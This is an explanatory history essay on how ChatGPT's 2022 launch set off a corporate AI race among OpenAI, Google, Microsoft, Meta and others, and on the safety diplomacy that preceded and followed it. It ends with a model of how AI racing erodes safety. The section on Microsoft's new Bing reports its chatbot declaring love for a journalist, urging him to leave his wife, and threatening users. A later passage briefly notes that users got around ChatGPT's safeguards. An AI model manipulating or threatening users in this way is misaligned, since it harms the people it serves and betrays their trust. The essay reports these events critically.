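# ChatGPT's release, the corporate AI race and government safety diplomacy

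## AI competition and AI diplomacy before November 2022

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an American AI company, released to the public on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, rival firms were rushing to release their own products. Within a year, the United States, China and more than twenty other countries had sent delegates to England to discuss the dangers of AI. Why did one product launch lead to both a commercial race and diplomacy, and how much of either would have happened anyway? Answering the second question requires a baseline, because states were already competing over AI and holding meetings about it years before the launch.

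### What the terms mean

ChatGPT is a chat interface to a large language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, divide the training into three stages. First, the developer runs trillions of words and word fragments through the model, most of them copied from the internet, and the model learns grammar and general knowledge by predicting what comes next. At this point the model only continues whatever text it receives, and the next two stages make it usable as an assistant. In the second, the developer trains it on a much smaller set of high-quality examples. In the third, people judge the model's answers, and the developer uses their preferences to adjust it until it follows instructions.

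Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so models soon lose the label. The British government made the term common in diplomacy in 2023, when it told Parliament that its planned summit would concentrate on risks from "the most powerful AI systems".

Corporate racing means firms building or releasing AI sooner than they otherwise would because they fear a rival will get there first. Two companies that ship similar products in the same month are not necessarily racing, since the underlying research may have matured for both of them. Safety diplomacy covers the talks, declarations and joint bodies through which governments deal with the dangers of advanced AI. It differs from national competitiveness policy, in which a state tries to put its own AI industry ahead of others through subsidies, public computing or export controls (rules against selling certain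 goods, here mainly advanced AI chips, to named countries). Several governments did both at once.

### National strategies and the chip controls

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, after the program AlphaGo beat the world champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), says the win helped drive Chinese investment in advanced AI and gave impetus to the plan. So a government had already responded to a technology shock (a sudden public event that changes beliefs about what a technology can do) by competing.

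China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" in its plan for the technology (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). By 2020, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the leading countries, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, some Chinese technologies were to lead the world, and the core industry was to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. The State Council acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips, among other things. It treated safety as secondary to getting ahead, but warned that AI might disrupt employment, violate privacy and strain international relations, and wanted China to be able to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025.

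American officials held similar views. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent advisory group led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It urged industry, universities and civil society to work together to win the global race, advised caution about regulation, and discussed export controls as a way to keep technology with military uses from China and other adversaries. The first Trump administration had already tightened restrictions on Chinese technology companies, especially Huawei, as Ritchie and colleagues recount.

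Other federal agencies wrote about AI much as the commission did. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) coded 63 strategic AI documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. Among other things, he looked for focusing events, political scientists' term for sudden events that move an issue up the agenda of the public and policymakers at once. The great majority of the events and statistics that officials cited concerned economic gain or geopolitical rivalry. Ethics appeared often in statements of purpose but much less often in specific proposals. Where officials did pursue an ethical aim, they tended to justify it commercially, arguing that trustworthy AI would win more customers. Schiff studied what agencies wrote, not what they did, and his sample stops in 2020. Even so, his findings give a fair picture of how federal officials were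 used to thinking about AI when ChatGPT was released two years later.

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before the launch, the United States moved from strategy to restriction. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered two rules, and the larger of them worked at several points of the supply chain:

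- Exporters now needed a licence to sell China certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them.
- Licence requirements also covered goods for Chinese supercomputers, and reached some products that foreign companies made outside the United States.
- Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories making chips above set thresholds, which for logic chips meant advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Factories under Chinese ownership faced a presumption of denial, while the bureau would judge those of multinationals case by case.
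- American citizens and companies could no longer support such factories without a licence.

Developers need large numbers of such chips to train the most capable models, so the controls directly affected who could build them. Officials justified the controls by citing weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making and human rights abuses, not chatbots. One assistant secretary, Thea Kendler, also pointed to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is the target of the 2017 plan. The controls targeted a weakness that the State Council had itself admitted. In the preceding months, the bureau had already placed company-by-company restrictions on particular AI chips. According to Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm, bureau officials at a briefing on 13 October tied the new rules to the aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase that Jake Sullivan, the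 national security adviser, had used in September.

The contest between Washington and Beijing began before ChatGPT's release, whatever influence ChatGPT later had on it. The most forceful measure of the period was also already in effect.

### Principles, a partnership and a summit that nobody called

AI diplomacy also predated ChatGPT. In May 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles under which AI should be inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. The principles are not legally binding, but a month later the G20, which includes both the United States and China, endorsed a set drawn from them. In June 2020 fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI, an idea of the Canadian and French governments. China was not a member. The partnership had expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the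 future of work and commercialisation, but no mandate to examine the most capable models for danger.

The European Union went furthest towards binding rules. The European Commission published a strategy in 2018, a white paper in February 2020 and a proposal for an AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Suppliers of AI for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit and policing, would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight before selling it. Chatbot suppliers would have a much lighter duty, to let people know that they were dealing with a machine. This scheme suits single-purpose programs but fits general-purpose language models badly, because the same model can draft a poem or screen job applicants. The original text contained no separate rules for such models, so legislators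 would have to add them later.

The proposal was still far from being law in late 2022. Eiras and colleagues judge that most of the rules states had passed by then dealt with deepfakes or control of information, and cite European election safeguards and Chinese regulations against online "rumours" as examples.

The closest forerunner of the later safety summits was a proposal from a House of Lords committee. Its 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, recommended that the British government convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019, with governments, industry, academia and civil society on as equal a footing as possible. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge had warned the committee of an AI "arms race" in which countries might disregard safety and ethics, and Vladimir Putin had recently declared that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The committee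 thought that Britain should steer the world away from such a race. Britain could not match American or Chinese investment, but it could bring countries together, and the members doubted that the United States would do so. China's government had told them that it hoped for closer co-operation with Britain on AI.

The UK Government replied to the recommendation in June 2018. It listed domestic bodies (a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council) and described a support package for the industry worth up to £950 million. It did not commit to a summit, and none took place by the end of 2019.

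The Lords' proposal for a London summit came long before ChatGPT, but unlike the Bletchley Park summit five years later, it did not focus on frontier AI. The committee wanted a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI in general. It had considered superintelligent machines and set them aside, judging the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

### What the firms had, and what they held back

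By the middle of 2022, at least three companies had language models that could hold a conversation or come close. Their rivalry dated back to at least 2015, when Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI partly in response to Google's growing strength in AI.

OpenAI sold its models to software developers. It had at first withheld an earlier model, GPT-2, from the public for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text in bulk. GPT-3 followed in 2020. OpenAI trained it on half a trillion words, and it had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, which made it the largest language model of its day, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). Developers' software sent it a piece of text through a programming interface and received a continuation. By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were building on GPT-3, and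 more than 300 applications were producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That November OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, crediting its progress on safeguards. During 2022 it offered developers improved models, which it later grouped under the name GPT-3.5 and used as the basis for ChatGPT.

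Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but would not release it to the public. The fullest account is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which was published some months after ChatGPT's release and relies partly on unnamed employees. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project called Meena. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, joined him, and the team renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to give outside researchers access, add LaMDA to the company's voice assistant and offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked them to stay but would not promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found a chatbot company, Character.

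Google had three kinds of reasons, some better supported by evidence than others. Inside the company, managers held that the chatbot did not meet Google's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020. Those principles dated from 2018, when employees revolted against a Pentagon contract for identifying drone targets.

Publicly, the company pointed to faults it had found in testing. In an October post for New Zealand readers, Google (2022) wrote that LaMDA could misunderstand identity terms and produce replies that stereotyped people by gender or cultural background, and that filters had reduced the risk without eliminating it. The post also announced AI Test Kitchen, a trial app whose narrow scope shows Google's caution. People could register their interest and, once admitted, try three LaMDA demonstrations: exploring an imagined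 place, breaking a goal into tasks, and having an open-ended conversation limited to the subject of dogs.

The third reason was commercial. Current and former employees told reporters that executives feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Google's leaders came close to confirming the fear about reputation, but only after ChatGPT's launch. In December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk" (The Independent, *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, 2022). On 5 December James Manyika, a senior vice president, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*, 2022). By then both statements also served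 to explain why a smaller company had released its chatbot first. Concern about harm and concern about revenue were both reasons to hold back in 2022, so Google's conduct could not show which weighed more until the two favoured different decisions.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, had an early version of its assistant Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Dario Amodei, a founder and the chief executive, said an early release might have pushed other companies to rush out models without proper safety checks. If his account is accurate, at least one company expected a race and gave up a head start to avoid starting it. But he was recalling, more than three years later, a decision that reflects well on him, so his account deserves less weight than a document from 2022 would.

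### What was missing

Very few people outside the industry had used any of this. OpenAI's closest thing to a mass product was DALL·E, which makes images from written descriptions. It grew from 200 invited users in March 2022 to more than 1.5 million that September (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). This growth hinted at the demand for such tools, but the audience was still small by the standards of consumer technology. The text models mostly reached people indirectly, inside other companies' software.

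Heads of government had not taken charge of the subject either, although some had spoken about it. In January 2018 Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, told the Davos meeting that she wanted her country to be the place where people came to seize AI's opportunities. Her successor, Boris Johnson, wondered at the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy followed directly from the speech. His government's National AI Strategy of 2021 left catastrophic risk to a section near the end, as a matter for future work. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, British ministers proposed that regulators concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

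## The launch and what it revealed

For most of 2022 OpenAI's staff were preparing to release GPT-4, a language model much stronger than the GPT-3.5 series that developers were using. ChatGPT, a smaller project, grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team tried WebGPT's conversational format with GPT-3.5, as several members recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). About 50 friends and relatives tested the prototype. Roughly one in ten used it every day, and two of them, both company founders, spent 12 to 16 hours a day on it. The team considered turning it into a tool for meetings, writing or coding, but John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted to keep it general.

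Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes in February 2023 that "none of us were that enamored by" the chatbot. According to the Forbes article, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues shelved it in autumn 2022 in favour of specialised tools. They reversed the decision in November, and staff had about two weeks to release it.

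### Why OpenAI hurried

The first detailed explanation appeared in the New York Times two months after the launch, in Kevin Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023). Roose reported that the order confused employees who had spent the year on GPT-4. Some executives feared that rivals would upstage the company by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought that a chatbot built on an old model would collect feedback for improving the new one. Roose relied on unnamed sources and did not say which rivals the executives had in mind.

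Later reporting, by Karen Hao and others, identified the rival as Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), reprinted by Inside Retail, gives the longest account. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to produce one as quickly as possible.

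The rumour was right that Anthropic had a chatbot, an early version of Claude that it was keeping from the public, but by Hao's account and others, Anthropic planned no imminent release. Claude came out a few months after ChatGPT. If the reporting is correct, the launch that set off the corporate race was itself an attempt to beat a rival, which OpenAI mistakenly believed was close to releasing its own chatbot. Anthropic's decision to wait did not prevent this, because OpenAI's executives could hear about the chatbot without hearing about that decision.

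OpenAI staff who have spoken on the record give other reasons. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, who worked on ChatGPT, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman both thought it important to give people early access to AI. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback and described the release as a step in "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing systems in stages and learning from each. Forbes reported that the specialised tools had failed to catch on inside the company, while programs such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a surge of activity in AI. None of these explanations mentions Anthropic. Schulman did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI had declined to comment to Roose.

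The explanations are compatible. A wish for feedback could explain why OpenAI released an unfinished product, but it hardly explains doing so at two weeks' notice, with the team cancelling its Thanksgiving plans. Fear of a rival does explain the haste, and it is the better-supported part of the story because Roose had reported it by February 2023, when memories were fresh. The evidence that Anthropic was that rival is weaker. It comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have spoken to more than one reporter, and Reuters published its version when OpenAI and Anthropic were feuding openly and competing to go public first.

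### A "low-key research preview"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November with a blog post and a short announcement by Altman on Twitter. Managers called it a "low-key research preview". Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not know it had launched. Helen Toner, then a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's case against the company that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner offered this as an example of secrecy, but OpenAI's low expectations for ChatGPT may also explain it.

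Those expectations were very low. One employee told Hao and Warzel about a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Staff who spoke to The Verge remembered a poll on the company's messaging system in which most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, which colleagues dismissed as wildly optimistic. The two accounts differ on the highest guess. Brockman told Weise, Metz and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech Muscles In*, that he had expected "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes".

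The pessimists had evidence for their view. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped earlier in 2022. In November Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days because it was making up research. OpenAI had also demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year, and hardly anyone had taken an interest.

Within hours of the launch, users in Japan had overloaded the servers. Brockman announced a million users after five days. When he announced two million in December, Altman asked him to delete the message. Citing two people familiar with Altman's views, Roose reported that Altman worried too much hype could bring a regulatory backlash.

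The most widely repeated figure, 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, is less certain. Analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated it at the start of February and said that ChatGPT had grown faster than any consumer application in history. Hu reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, a Reuters article, that the analysts used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. The data indicated about 13 million different visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. Similarweb did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it to confirm the numbers.

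That same week, two people with knowledge of OpenAI's figures gave Roose much lower numbers of more than 30 million total users and roughly five million visits a day. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, since 13 million daily visitors must make at least 13 million visits a day. Willison thought the insiders' figure was much more reliable, because Similarweb bases its estimates on information from some browser extensions. Even the lower figure meant that ChatGPT had grown much faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

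### What people learned from it

Very little of this success came from a large improvement in ability. OpenAI had finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 model in early 2022. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI do what its users want, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that developers had had access to "the same basic models" for almost a year. Schulman added that the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially.

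OpenAI added training in conversation. Human trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the company mixed these with the examples it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier model tuned to follow instructions. Fedus said that the conversational data had a large positive effect. ChatGPT was better at inferring what users wanted, handled follow-up questions and refused many improper requests. Specialists found that the writing had improved but the weaknesses were much the same, as the title of one early review, *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, suggests.

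OpenAI had just given developers davinci-003, another new model from the same series as ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered both on ChatGPT's launch day. The public took up ChatGPT, which was free and needed no programming.

The launch showed what benchmarks could not: how many people wanted such a tool, what using one was like, and what would happen to a company that released one with known faults.

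The size of the demand surprised even OpenAI. "Honestly, we don't understand," Leike said three months later, when asked what was driving it. Companies that had built chatbots but not released them now knew roughly how much demand they were missing, but only for a free product. Altman put the computing cost of an average conversation at "single-digit cents", which Roose estimated likely came to millions of dollars a week. OpenAI didn't announce a $20 monthly subscription until the beginning of February 2023, and rivals began to respond before anyone knew whether enough people would pay.

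Using ChatGPT directly mattered most to people outside the industry. Before the launch, politicians who wanted to understand language models had to rely on briefings or on demonstrations chosen by someone else. Afterward, anyone with a browser could ask ChatGPT to write a speech or explain a law, and judge the result. Researchers at Google or Anthropic had much less to learn from this because they had been talking to such systems for a year or more. "We work on these models so much, we forget how surprising they can be," Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven. School districts, including New York City's, banned ChatGPT to stop pupils from cheating. In late January, Altman went to Washington to explain its strengths and weaknesses to lawmakers.

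Trying ChatGPT left a vivid impression that could be misleading. Users saw its fluent prose immediately but often noticed its errors only later, if at all. Altman himself called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warned people not to rely on it for anything important.

The launch also taught companies about the risk of releasing a chatbot with known faults. In the launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that it would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. Staff and outside groups had tried to make it fail before release. Agarwal said they found unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 already produced. Schulman said ChatGPT was ready to release if it was more factual and safer than the models already available. That standard compared it with existing products and did not establish that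 it was safe in itself. Users soon found ways around its safeguards.

By early February, OpenAI had tens of millions of users and a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. Weise and colleagues interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers and concluded that fears of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed the large technology companies before ChatGPT's launch but mattered less afterward. Google declared a "code red" after the launch.

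ChatGPT's success showed the rewards of releasing a flawed chatbot, but it was weak evidence that the public would forgive any company for doing so. Galactica had failed that same month, and OpenAI was a small firm that called its product a preview. Larger firms could not assume that the public would be as lenient with them. Agarwal noted in March 2023 that a single false answer from Google or Microsoft had become "such a big issue", because people expect search engines to be right.

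### The stronger model that OpenAI had not released

People who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 were using a less advanced model than one OpenAI had already trained. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI then began testing GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and engaged more than 50 outside experts to help. Rumours about GPT-4 were already circulating on the day ChatGPT launched, but the public did not know that the model had been trained. OpenAI staff had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, Brockman wrote a year later in a post quoted in Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*.

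OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and had once considered releasing the assistant that month too. Roose also reported that the plan had been to release GPT-4 in early 2023 with a few chatbots for people to try it. If executives had kept to that plan, the technology shock would have come about three and a half months later, from a better product. So if the Anthropic rumour was decisive, it probably brought the shock forward by only a few months.

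That estimate could be too low. According to Forbes, OpenAI had shelved its general chatbot, so it might not have offered one free to everybody in March. OpenAI also improved GPT-4 with feedback from ChatGPT's users, according to its *GPT-4* (2023), and used ChatGPT data to reduce the model's tendency to make things up. Without the earlier launch, GPT-4 might have come out later or in a rougher state. On the other hand, other developers had working chatbots by then, and any of them could have released one first.

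If OpenAI had waited and launched once, in March 2023, the public would also have seen a more capable system without the impression of such rapid progress. Instead, people had just got used to ChatGPT when GPT-4, a visibly stronger model, replaced it as the best available. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements. The two models came from separate training runs that had ended months apart in 2022, but to outsiders the improvement seemed to have taken less than four months.

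## How rival firms responded

Google had more to lose from ChatGPT than any other company. Its search engine brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Fortune. Yet OpenAI had not been among its main worries. When an interviewer asked Sundar Pichai in September 2022 who Google's competitors were, he named large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and TikTok. Kevin Roose reminded him of that answer the following March, in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). Pichai said that Google had followed OpenAI's models and knew how good its researchers were, but that he was surprised by how much the public liked the product. He suggested that Google had perhaps paid more attention to what such models got wrong.

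### Google's "code red"

Grant and Metz of The New York Times first reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". A memo and an audio recording they obtained showed that Pichai had joined a series of meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of numerous groups. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments would help develop and release new AI products until the company's conference in May. Google also told employees to build image generators like OpenAI's DALL·E. One executive described the effort as make or break for the company's future.

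Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had spent little time at the company since giving up their daily roles in 2019. In December 2022, at Pichai's invitation, they met with executives several times, approved plans and suggested chatbot features for search, according to a second New York Times article, published in January 2023 and reprinted by Khaleej Times. The New York Times had also seen a slide presentation in which Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

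Much of that list probably predated ChatGPT. Less than two weeks after the launch, a council of senior executives met to review products due in May, including an image generator and a third version of AI Test Kitchen. The slides also mentioned a wallpaper maker for phones and an application that displayed shoes in three dimensions. Google can hardly have started all of these in that time. The code red seems mainly to have given existing projects a deadline and more people. Google did this while shrinking overall, with Alphabet announcing about 12,000 job cuts in January.

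Google set up a fast track called the "Green Lane" to press the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the chatbot in search, but in other products Google aimed to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. Google also found that its tools were worse than OpenAI's at detecting hateful, sexual or violent material, based on figures OpenAI had published.

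Pichai told Hard Fork that the fast track only removed the kind of bottlenecks that build up in a large company, and that Google's commitment to safety was "unwavering". Both could be partly true, since a slow review is not necessarily careful. But Google said in the slides, which it wrote for its own staff, that it would accept more risk, and removing bottlenecks does not require that.

In the same interview Pichai said, "I did not issue a code red." He said he had asked teams to move with urgency and that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Google's search dominance made it complacent* that Pichai did not deny that somebody had declared one. Who used the phrase has little bearing on what Google did.

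ChatGPT set off the alarm at Google, and Microsoft then added to it. Grant and Metz reported the code red in December 2022, a month before Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. At the 2023 antitrust trial over Google's search business, US Justice Department lawyers argued that Google dropped its hesitation as soon as the deal and Microsoft's plans for Bing became public, according to Fortune (2023). That account fits the timing poorly, but it suited the government's case that Google innovated only under competitive pressure.

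On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, an "experimental" chatbot built on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). In a promotional video, a user asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard's suggestions included that the telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took the first one in 2004. Reuters spotted the mistake just before Google held a presentation that also disappointed investors, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value that day (RTÉ, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong*). Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the error and how much to the presentation. A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with outside testers.

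Google hurried to release Bard, which opened to the public in March to a lukewarm response. Pichai said the company had deliberately used one of its smaller models, and compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars.

In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. DeepMind had typically worked on ideas without direct uses in Google's products. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) quotes Pichai as saying the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis's note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), also called for greater speed and simpler decisions, and for building AI safely. Google workers told Bloomberg that the company was making compromises on misinformation and other harms in order to catch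 up.

Pichai suggested in 2025 that Google would have launched a chatbot even without ChatGPT, saying that "in a different world" it would probably have done so a few months later (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). He has continued to attribute the wait to reliability, most recently in The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Because Google came second, he has reason to say that it was nearly ready. If he is right, ChatGPT affected when Google launched its chatbot, and in what condition, more than whether it launched one.

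### Microsoft and the new Bing

ChatGPT was an opportunity for Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023 it agreed to invest a reported $10 billion more. On 7 February, the day before Google's presentation, it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he wanted to make it come out and dance.

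Microsoft began work on the new Bing before ChatGPT's release. Jordi Ribas, who led search engineering at Microsoft, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with the company the previous summer. The new Bing is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT caused Microsoft to enter the market, though ChatGPT's success gave the product a much larger audience.

Bing's chatbot had problems within days. In Microsoft's demonstration, it had misreported figures from the clothing company Gap's accounts, though few people noticed at the time. In a two-hour conversation with Roose, it called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It insulted and threatened other users. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It loosened the limits over the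 following weeks and kept the chatbot running, whereas Meta had withdrawn Galactica within days.

Google's business held up much better than its executives had feared. In April 2023 news broke that Samsung was considering Bing as the default search engine on its phones. The contract was worth an estimated $3 billion a year to Google, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 3% that day, according to Meyer. But Google's share of the search market stayed at around 90%, and its search revenue rose to about $175 billion in 2023.

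### Meta, Amazon and xAI

Meta was among the other companies that followed in the first half of 2023. In February it released LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked the models online. A few days after the release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new group for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content). In July Meta offered the next version of LLaMA free for most commercial uses. Meta had a large AI laboratory long before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's launch changed how fast and how openly Meta turned research into products.

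Amazon's cloud business sold computing power and tools to other companies, and Amazon took the same approach to language models. In April it announced Bedrock, a service that let its cloud customers use models from several developers. In September it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

Elon Musk signed a public letter in March calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He had set up his own AI company, xAI, that month. He announced it in July, and it released a chatbot, Grok, in November. Musk had worried about AI for years and may have meant what he signed. His decision to compete anyway suggests that concern about a race does little to keep a founder out of it if he expects others to continue.

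### Why the launch could change a decision

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how ChatGPT's release could lead a cautious company to launch its own chatbot, even though that chatbot had not become any safer.

Suppose an incumbent expects to lose 4 from releasing an unreliable chatbot, through embarrassment, lawsuits and lost trust. It would lose 20 if it waited and a rival's chatbot took its users. The company waits as long as it puts the probability of losing its users below 0.2, because the expected loss from waiting is then less than 4. If its first estimate is 0.05, the expected loss from waiting is 1, and it keeps the chatbot in the laboratory. Then a rival launches, millions of people sign up, and the company raises its estimate to 0.5. The expected loss from waiting is now 10, so the company releases its chatbot.

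Managers in this example can care about safety as much as they did before, because the cost stays at 4. The example assumes that releasing a chatbot prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the company would release at any probability above 0.4, which is still below its new estimate.

Google's behaviour fits this quite well. Pichai left OpenAI out of his list of competitors in September, and by December an executive was speaking of the company's survival in its current form. The calculation also shows why an embarrassing failure need not end a race. After Bard's error, Google might reasonably have raised its estimate of the cost of release. But with a loss of 20 and a probability of 0.5, waiting would become the better choice only if that cost exceeded 10. The cost of 4 includes harm to users or the public only to the extent that it also hurts the company.

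A firm can also release early to keep others out. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, or another competitor did. Such a release, he wrote, "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email emerged in Musk's lawsuit, and Willison (2026) quotes it. OpenAI did not release a language model of that kind until 2025, but the email shows that Altman was already thinking in terms of a race before ChatGPT's launch, which supposedly started it.

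### A model of racing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already analysed such incentives in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report published in a journal in 2016. The paper concerns teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world, a much larger prize than a popular chatbot.

Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, which determines how fast it could work without precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. A team that wins safely receives 1. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that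 a disaster in this model hurts all the teams equally, since everyone receives 0. Each team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

Armstrong and his colleagues solved the model for three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team's capability is public.

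When capabilities are public, the highest safety level the leading team can choose without being overtaken is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as disaster, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can choose safety of 0.9, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake it.

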